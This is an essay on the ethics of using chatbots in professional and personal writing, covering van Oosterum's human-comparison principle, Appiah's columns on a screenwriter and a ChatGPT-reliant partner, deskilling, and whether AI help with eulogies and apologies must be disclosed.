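Van Oosterum tests whether a chatbot may do a job by asking whether a human may do it. In the version Weinberg quotes, the test combines two claims. Other things equal, a chatbot may do the job if a human may, and a chatbot may not if a human may not. Van Oosterum presents these claims as equivalent, but they aren't. Weinberg takes him to mean both, and rewrites the principle for professional writing: it is permissible to have an AI perform a writing task if and only if it is permissible to have a human perform it.

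The screenwriter's first use of AI, for research, is easy to accept because writers hire researchers. Getting feedback from it is also acceptable, since writers routinely show drafts to colleagues, and van Oosterum's examples of acceptable help include generating objections to his thesis.

Writing scenes is different, because van Oosterum defends AI help with tasks "ancillary" to the main job, and writing scenes is a screenwriter's main job. He rules out having a model write an article without acknowledging it, and putting two of ChatGPT's scenes into a script without telling the studio looks like a smaller case of the same thing. But two people may write a script together if the studio knows about both of them, so his principle seems to allow the scenes once the screenwriter has told the studio. Appiah reaches much the same conclusion from the guild's rules.

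Weinberg mainly criticizes the phrase "other things equal". If it sets aside every moral difference between using a person and using a machine, he argues, the principle is useless, because people want to know about those differences. He would drop the phrase and let other reasons override the principle. He doesn't think differences in ability between humans and AI matter, since the principle covers what writers may do, not what they must do. He allows that the principle might have to change if AI changes a great deal.

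The second half needs exceptions even now. It would be wrong to make a junior writer produce 40 versions of a scene overnight for no pay, but asking ChatGPT for them seems fine. When a screenwriter takes credit for a junior colleague's scene, the colleague loses credit they had earned and the studio is misled about who can write. If a chatbot wrote the scene, only the studio has a complaint. So the comparison with a human helper works best when the writer also asks who would be wronged if the helper were human, and whether that person is still involved when the helper is a chatbot.

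In an earlier discussion at Daily Nous, a commenter argued that authors needn't put a chatbot's suggested rewording in quotation marks and cite it. Nobody expects that of students whose advisers suggest a rewording during a meeting. Anyone who demands it for a chatbot's suggestions must therefore either demand it for advisers' suggestions too or hold that a chatbot's advice is different in kind. The commenter thought both positions reasonable but rejected them. By this reasoning, the screenwriter would not need to label a line reworded after ChatGPT's notes. The argument applies less well to a whole scene, which is more than an adviser usually supplies.

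It can be hard to tell where giving notes ends and writing scenes begins. In the discussion of the *Ethics* policy, Matthew Hammerton described a referee who asks Claude how to soften a harsh report and adopts some of its suggestions. Douglas Portmore replied that this is editing for tone, and that the referee still generated the report. That seems right for a few sentences, but a screenwriter who accepted a suggestion for every line of a scene could end up with much the same scene ChatGPT would have written on request.

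### Nyholm on degrees of authorship

Nyholm's account fits that gradual change better because it doesn't require a point at which editing becomes writing. In the interview with Miller, he says that someone can be fully the author of a text or just "kind of" its author. The screenwriter who used ChatGPT for research has as strong a claim to the script as one who went to the library. Feedback weakens the claim a little if the writer adopts many of the suggestions. The writer who chose the purpose of the two scenes and made a few tweaks is only "kind of" their author, but is still the author of the rest of the screenplay.

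The account has no measure of how much somebody did. By word count, ChatGPT did nearly all the work on those scenes. But Appiah thinks the hard part of screenwriting is building an arc and planting details that matter later. If so, a writer who plots the whole story and leaves some dialogue to a chatbot may have a better claim to credit than one who gets the plot from the chatbot and writes every line. Nyholm could accept this, since he mentions planning as well as drafting among the jobs people hand over.

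He also argues against giving the missing share of authorship to the AI, citing what he calls the "elusive author problem", which he bases on a point by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics. Successive messages in one chat may go to different data centres, and perhaps to different versions of the model. What seems to the user like a single partner may be a network of computers in several cities. Anyone who wants to credit a co-author must either name the whole scattered system or admit that there is no distinct individual to name. A critic could object that people often credit scattered groups, such as the visual-effects company on a film. Unlike the network, though, such a company has members who did the work and can answer for it.

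Nyholm describes himself as "old school" for caring about authors at all. He contrasts himself with his friend David Gunkel, who thinks that writing with AI makes a person less of an author and the result more of a new type of product. Many television studios may see scripts in roughly the same way. A studio pays for a script it can film. If it agreed to the use of ChatGPT, it got what it paid for, and the screenwriter can take the fee with a clear conscience, even if two of the scenes have no full author.

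The student's $1,000 was different because the society was rewarding a student for writing an essay, not buying one. It may also have wanted students to practise, which Appiah told the schoolteacher is how writing improves. An essay that no person fully wrote defeats that purpose even if it is the best entry. The screenwriter would be in the student's position if the same script were entered for a writing award. The studio's consent wouldn't help, because the judges would be honouring the writer for scenes ChatGPT had written, without having agreed to do so.

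## Personal messages and the duty to disclose

None of Appiah's known replies is about a toast, eulogy, apology, letter or text message that a chatbot wrote for someone. The closest is his 2026 reply about the partner who consults ChatGPT or Claude before almost every decision. Emails come up only in passing there, and Appiah doesn't discuss telling their recipients about AI. Readers can therefore only infer what he would say about a eulogy, though several other writers have addressed the question directly.

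### The partner who asks ChatGPT

In the Italian translation, the letter writer is a woman and her partner is a man. She says he has been using AI this way for about a year. When he has an email to write, Claude suggests a tool that will do it for him. When he has to negotiate a lease renewal, he asks the AI for an answer. He talks to ChatGPT every day, feels that it knows him better than he knows himself, and has used AI to analyse the couple's arguments. She doesn't object to using it to save time, for instance to learn how to roast a chicken. But she loves him partly for his sharp, critical mind, and she thinks people should use their own resources before they turn to technology.

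Appiah briefly advises her to raise the matter by telling him plainly what she feels. He spends most of the reply explaining why her complaint is reasonable.

One reason concerns the partner's own life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people with their own plan of life need observation to see, reasoning and judgment to foresee, discernment to decide, and firmness to keep to their decision. Appiah infers that if you hand your decisions to a machine, your life in a sense stops belonging to you, because your own reasoning no longer guides it. His essay on AI and moral character for Microsoft's magazine, listed in The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026), also draws on Mill and discusses the idea that people's choices shape them.

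Mill was criticising people who let custom choose for them. Asking for advice is different, because someone who consults a lawyer about a lease and then decides whether to sign has used most of the faculties on Mill's list. The letter writer says the partner consults a chatbot before he decides, but not how often he overrules it. If he weighs its answers and rejects some, Mill's argument applies much less to him.

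Appiah's other reason is that the partner is letting conversations with a chatbot replace real ones. The partner praised ChatGPT for advice about work that she had already given him, and Appiah coins the word "botsplaining" for this. It is a play on "mansplaining", in which a man explains to a woman something she already knows. Here a chatbot did the explaining, with a machine's authority. Appiah says the partner seems to have forgotten that a language model isn't a person, and that he has let an overly talkative third presence into the relationship.

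A kinder explanation may be that people sometimes accept advice only when they hear it a second time. Her partner may even have typed her suggestions into ChatGPT and received a reply that supported them. But she would still have reason to be hurt that he thanked the chatbot.

The partner had told her that the advice came from ChatGPT, so he misled nobody about its source. Disclosure can prevent that kind of false belief, but it can't make up for inattention, and here it showed her how little he had taken in when she spoke.

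Appiah doesn't comment on the couple's arguments. If the partner described them to a chatbot, he shared her words as well as his own, and she might object to that even if the analysis made him easier to live with.

### Constitutive deskilling

Appiah tells the letter writer that people can lose some skills without much regret, such as shoeing horses or folding road maps, but that critical thinking isn't one of them. Losing it, he says, would be constitutive deskilling, an idea he had already introduced in *The Age of De-Skilling* (Appiah, 2025), published in *The Atlantic* on 26 October, about three weeks after the screenwriter column.

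In the essay, Appiah argues that "de-skilling" covers very different losses, most of them benign. Telegraph operators' fluency in Morse code became useless when the telegraph lines disappeared. A neuroscientist Appiah knows uses language models to draft the boilerplate in grant proposals, and doesn't mind getting worse at writing it because he doesn't consider it science. Other losses come with a larger gain. After doctors had spent three months using an AI system that flags polyps during colonoscopies, their unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. But a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients found that AI assistance raised overall detection by roughly 20 percent. Appiah thinks it would be irresponsible for these doctors to refuse the help out of pride.

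Appiah is more worried about what he calls erosive deskilling, in which people's basic abilities decline with nothing gained in return. His example is a pilot who has supervised the autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. Even then, it may be enough for a few people to keep the skill. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in case an enemy jammed GPS, although most sailors will never need it.

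Appiah considers constitutive deskilling worse because it affects judgment, imagination, empathy and "the feel for meaning and proportion", which he calls "daily practices" rather than "backups". Someone whose friend's father has died needs their own empathy and can't rely on a few specialists for it, as a fleet can rely on a few navigators. He expects the damage to be gradual, with shallower conversation, less appetite for ambiguity, and a drift into automatic phrases where people once searched for the right word.

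That remark about the right word is the nearest he comes to personal writing. It suggests that someone who has a chatbot write every condolence letter will get less practice at imagining what a grieving friend needs to hear. This is an inference, since neither the essay nor the reply mentions condolence letters. It is a reason to avoid a habit, so it has little force against using a chatbot for a single eulogy by someone who has written many. The sender would miss the practice even if the letter comforted the friend and the sender admitted to using AI.

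The essay also supports some help. Appiah approves of chatbots that help scientists who struggle with English to draft statements for ethics boards, because that difficulty has little to do with the quality of their research. When a mourner has to speak in a second language, their difficulty similarly has little to do with how much they loved the dead person.

Constitutive deskilling has not been established as an effect of chatbots, and Appiah calls it a "prospect". He cites a study of several hundred people in Britain, in which younger participants relied more on AI and scored lower on a critical-thinking test. But people who are weaker at critical thinking may be more inclined to ask a chatbot. The colonoscopy study is better evidence of a lost skill, though spotting polyps is a very different skill from empathy. The letter writer complains that the partner no longer thinks things through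 for himself, which doesn't show that he has lost the ability.

### Borrowed words and real feelings

People have long used other people's words to express their feelings. Someone who buys a birthday card with a printed verse may mean every line, and a daughter who reads a poem at her father's funeral isn't insincere just because a poet wrote it. The same goes for a chatbot's text if the sender reads it and means it.

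Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, an essay for the Prindle Institute, partly accepts this argument. She discusses Vanderbilt's ChatGPT email about a shooting at Michigan State University. Vanderbilt apologised for the email, but Weirich finds it unclear what there was to apologise for, because the email wasn't insincere and nobody could fault the wording. Administrators normally write such letters by finding and adapting similar ones, which isn't so different from what ChatGPT does.

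Weirich then considers messages written by humans. A high-school student gets their mother to write an apology, a university pays a freelancer to express sympathy for its students, and a man sends a new partner the love letter he wrote to the previous one. The recipients could reasonably be disappointed in each case, so she concludes that the lack of a human author isn't the main problem with AI messages. She calls the main problem "emotional outsourcing", which means avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something else. The man who reused his love letter gave the task to his former self.

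Her comparison with human helpers resembles van Oosterum's principle about professional writing, but in these cases it mostly counts against using a chatbot. For example, someone who shouldn't have their mother write their apology shouldn't have ChatGPT write it either.

Weirich objects that when a chatbot writes a personal message, at least some of the thought behind it is missing. Writing a thank-you note is itself a way of appreciating someone, and working out how to express care for a community is part of caring for it. She doesn't object to formulaic messages. Everyone relies on social scripts to some extent, and she points out that a taboo on admitting it puts some neurodivergent people at a disadvantage.

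Others put this more strongly. *Don't Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, quotes the writer Dan Brooks, whose friend became convinced during a funeral that AI had written the eulogy. The friend felt that a computer had saved the speaker from thinking about the dead man. Brooks says he doesn't want friendships to become more efficient, for the same reason that he doesn't want "a robot that pets the dog for me". *Please don't use A.I. to text your family* (Wysocki, 2026), in the Jesuit magazine *America*, treats even text messages to relatives as a matter of what people value about being human, not just convenience.

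Brooks's comparison works well for a message whose whole purpose is contact, like a text to your brother to say you're thinking of him. But mourners also want a eulogy to say something true and well put about the person they have lost, and a devoted friend may be bad at that. Alice MacLachlan, a philosopher at York University in Toronto who works on the ethics of apology, describes a similar tension in an interview carried by Good Morning America. She says people expect such messages to express emotion directly but also to be carefully worded.

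A chatbot can improve an apology without making it more sincere. Suppose Daniel missed his sister's graduation because he forgot the date, and his draft says he is sorry if she was upset. A chatbot tells him to drop the "if" and admit that he forgot. The new version is a better apology, and it is also more sincere if the advice made him see that he had been dodging the blame. But he could paste in the same sentence without thinking about it, and his sister couldn't tell the difference.

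The effort that matters is mainly the thinking, and someone can do a lot of it and still get help with the prose. A Toronto Life columnist answered a reader who was livid that a cousin had used AI for the reader's father's eulogy. The columnist advised keeping the outrage in proportion to the chatbot's contribution. If the cousin had typed in heartfelt material and the chatbot had only tied it together, the offence was smaller than if he had asked for "a eulogy about an uncle".

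Weirich also allows for people who would be hurt by doing the thinking themselves. Writing about grief may bring back an old trauma, and she asks, without answering, whether it might be merciful to let a language model write the first draft. For people who feel unable to give the recipient the words they deserve, she says that seeking help is understandable and may even be an act of care.

A greeting card shows that borrowed words can be sincere, but it is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears, because anyone who opens one can see that a company printed the verse. The recipient therefore takes the card as a sign that the sender chose it and remembered the date. A chatbot's letter, however, looks as if the sender had composed it.

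### When silence misleads

*When is it morally wrong to not disclose use of AI?* (Rationale Magazine, 2026), co-written by the philosopher Thomas Montefiore of Macquarie University, compares two cases. In one, you use ChatGPT to tidy your meeting notes and say nothing when a colleague remarks on how clear they are. In the other, you are at your mother's funeral, where her best friend gives a heartfelt eulogy, and you later learn that AI wrote all of it.

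The article treats both silences as deceptive and explains how using the philosopher John Danaher's framework, which separates deception about the outside world from deception about the deceiver's own feelings or abilities. You may well be able to write clear notes, so your colleague may be right about your ability but wrong to think you showed it on this occasion. Similarly, the friend may have wished your mother well, but the eulogy didn't show it in the way you thought.

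Montefiore and the co-author consider the silence about the notes objectionable but permissible, because it is trivial. People don't announce that they used a spellchecker, although using one would matter at a spelling bee. Silence about the eulogy isn't trivial, because it matters to you that the eulogy came from the friend. But they think even that silence could be permissible if she was too grief-stricken to write anything in time and endorsed what the AI produced.

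This makes the duty to disclose depend on what the recipient thinks the message shows. An email that moves a dinner to eight o'clock only gives the new time, while a love letter is supposed to show that somebody sat down and thought about you. A bereaved daughter, unlike the painter, may have no decision to make, but she may remember the eulogy for years as proof of how well the friend knew her mother. That belief is still largely true if the friend supplied the memories and AI improved the sentences, but not if the friend supplied only a name and two dates.

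AARP, the American organisation for older people, is more permissive in *I’m Writing a Friend’s Eulogy. Can I Use AI?* Its columnist says that if someone compliments your eulogy after the service, you don't have to reveal that AI helped you draft it, especially if you used it only to brainstorm. The columnist reasons that a compliment probably means you struck the right tone, which was the goal. That is sensible if the mourner says "You got him exactly right", since you can agree without claiming to have written every word. It is less convincing if the mourner says "You must have spent days on that" when you spent five minutes.

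A notice about AI would be out of place on a condolence card, but disclosure can be as simple as "I had some help finding the words", which people already say when a friend has helped them. Someone who used ChatGPT to help write a eulogy can also choose when to mention it. The widow doesn't need to hear about it at the graveside, but if she later asks for a copy because she thinks the speaker wrote it alone, that would be a good moment to tell her.

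The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, gives the simpler advice not to use one for a love note or a condolence letter at all. On apologies, it argues that you undermine your sincerity by passing off the machine's words as your own. Strictly, that objection would not apply to someone who admitted to having had help, though that person would then have to face the recipient's reaction.

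### The price of admitting it

Omri Asscher and colleagues tested that reaction with apologies. According to Good Morning America, they gave participants identical apologies and told some of them that the writer had used AI tools. Those participants were less likely to believe that the apology conveyed genuine emotion. Asscher suspects that people would react the same way to eulogies and wedding vows, which the experiment didn't test.

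Rationale Magazine cites other research with similar results, showing that people generally value AI's output less and regard those who use it as less competent and less authentic. Senders therefore have a strong incentive not to disclose that they used AI.

A sender who discloses AI help loses trust, while someone who used AI in the same way and hid it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. The loss may also be unfair. Participants who heard about the AI tools doubted the writer's feelings, but the writer might have been deeply sorry and merely bad at writing. Both points could seem to weaken the duty to disclose.

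But people usually still have a duty to disclose something when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A man selling a car that has been in a crash will get less for it if he says so, and the lower price is a good sign that buyers want to know. By the same reasoning, the experiment suggests that recipients care about AI help and that a sender who hides it is withholding something that matters to them.

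This argument needs a limit, because people also care about things that are none of their business. A job applicant needn't reveal her religion to an employer who would hold it against her, because the employer's interest doesn't make it relevant to the job. The duty to disclose depends on whether the recipient has a good reason to care, which a survey of reactions can't determine.

Someone who receives an apology usually has reason to care whether a chatbot wrote it. If you apologize to your sister, she wants to know whether you understand what you did, and an apology that took you an afternoon is better evidence of that than one that took ten seconds. If you don't tell her you used ChatGPT, she may think you understand more than you do. Telling her may make her underestimate your remorse, but that likely loss of trust is a poor excuse for silence and a good reason to write the apology yourself.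 A colleague has much less reason to care whether a chatbot tidied your meeting notes, and a rule requiring everyone to disclose such help might do some harm to honest people's reputations while telling others little of use.

Secrecy also harms people who never use AI. While listening to the eulogy, Brooks's friend became convinced that the speaker had used AI. He may have been right, but a nervous speaker who falls back on stock phrases can sound much like a chatbot. If mourners come to expect undisclosed AI use, some of them will suspect speakers who spent a week writing every line themselves.

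### Appiah's advice against GPT-4's

The experiments comparing Appiah with a chatbot seem at first to suggest otherwise. Terwiesch and Meincke's judges found GPT-4's advice about as useful as his. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reported in July 2024 that a second study had found a chatbot's advice at least as good as his. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Terwiesch used to love the column but no longer reads it.

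Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge some limits to their Wharton study. Developers train models like GPT-4 on people's reactions, which probably makes the models' advice more agreeable and may have raised GPT-4's scores. The training data very likely included some of Appiah's earlier columns, which may explain part of GPT-4's success. They also caution against generalising beyond 20 pieces of advice from one columnist.

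Even if the result held for every column Appiah has written, it wouldn't show that recipients don't care about the source. The judges didn't know which advice was his. That is the right way to compare the quality of two texts, because it stops people from favouring a famous philosopher or marking down a machine, but it can't show whether knowing the source would change their response. Asscher's experiment tested this by keeping the words the same and changing what people believed about the source. In that experiment, the source did matter.

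The judges also had no relationship with either adviser. They rated how useful the advice was, which is most of what a stranger wants from a newspaper column. Readers could still fairly complain if the magazine printed GPT-4's replies under Appiah's name. An apology or a love letter is different, because the recipient wants it from one particular person.

The woman who wrote to Appiah about her partner experienced something like the reverse of the blind test. By her account, she and ChatGPT gave the same advice about work, so a judge who didn't know the source would have had to rate them equally. Her partner knew the source of both and praised the chatbot's advice, which hurt her.
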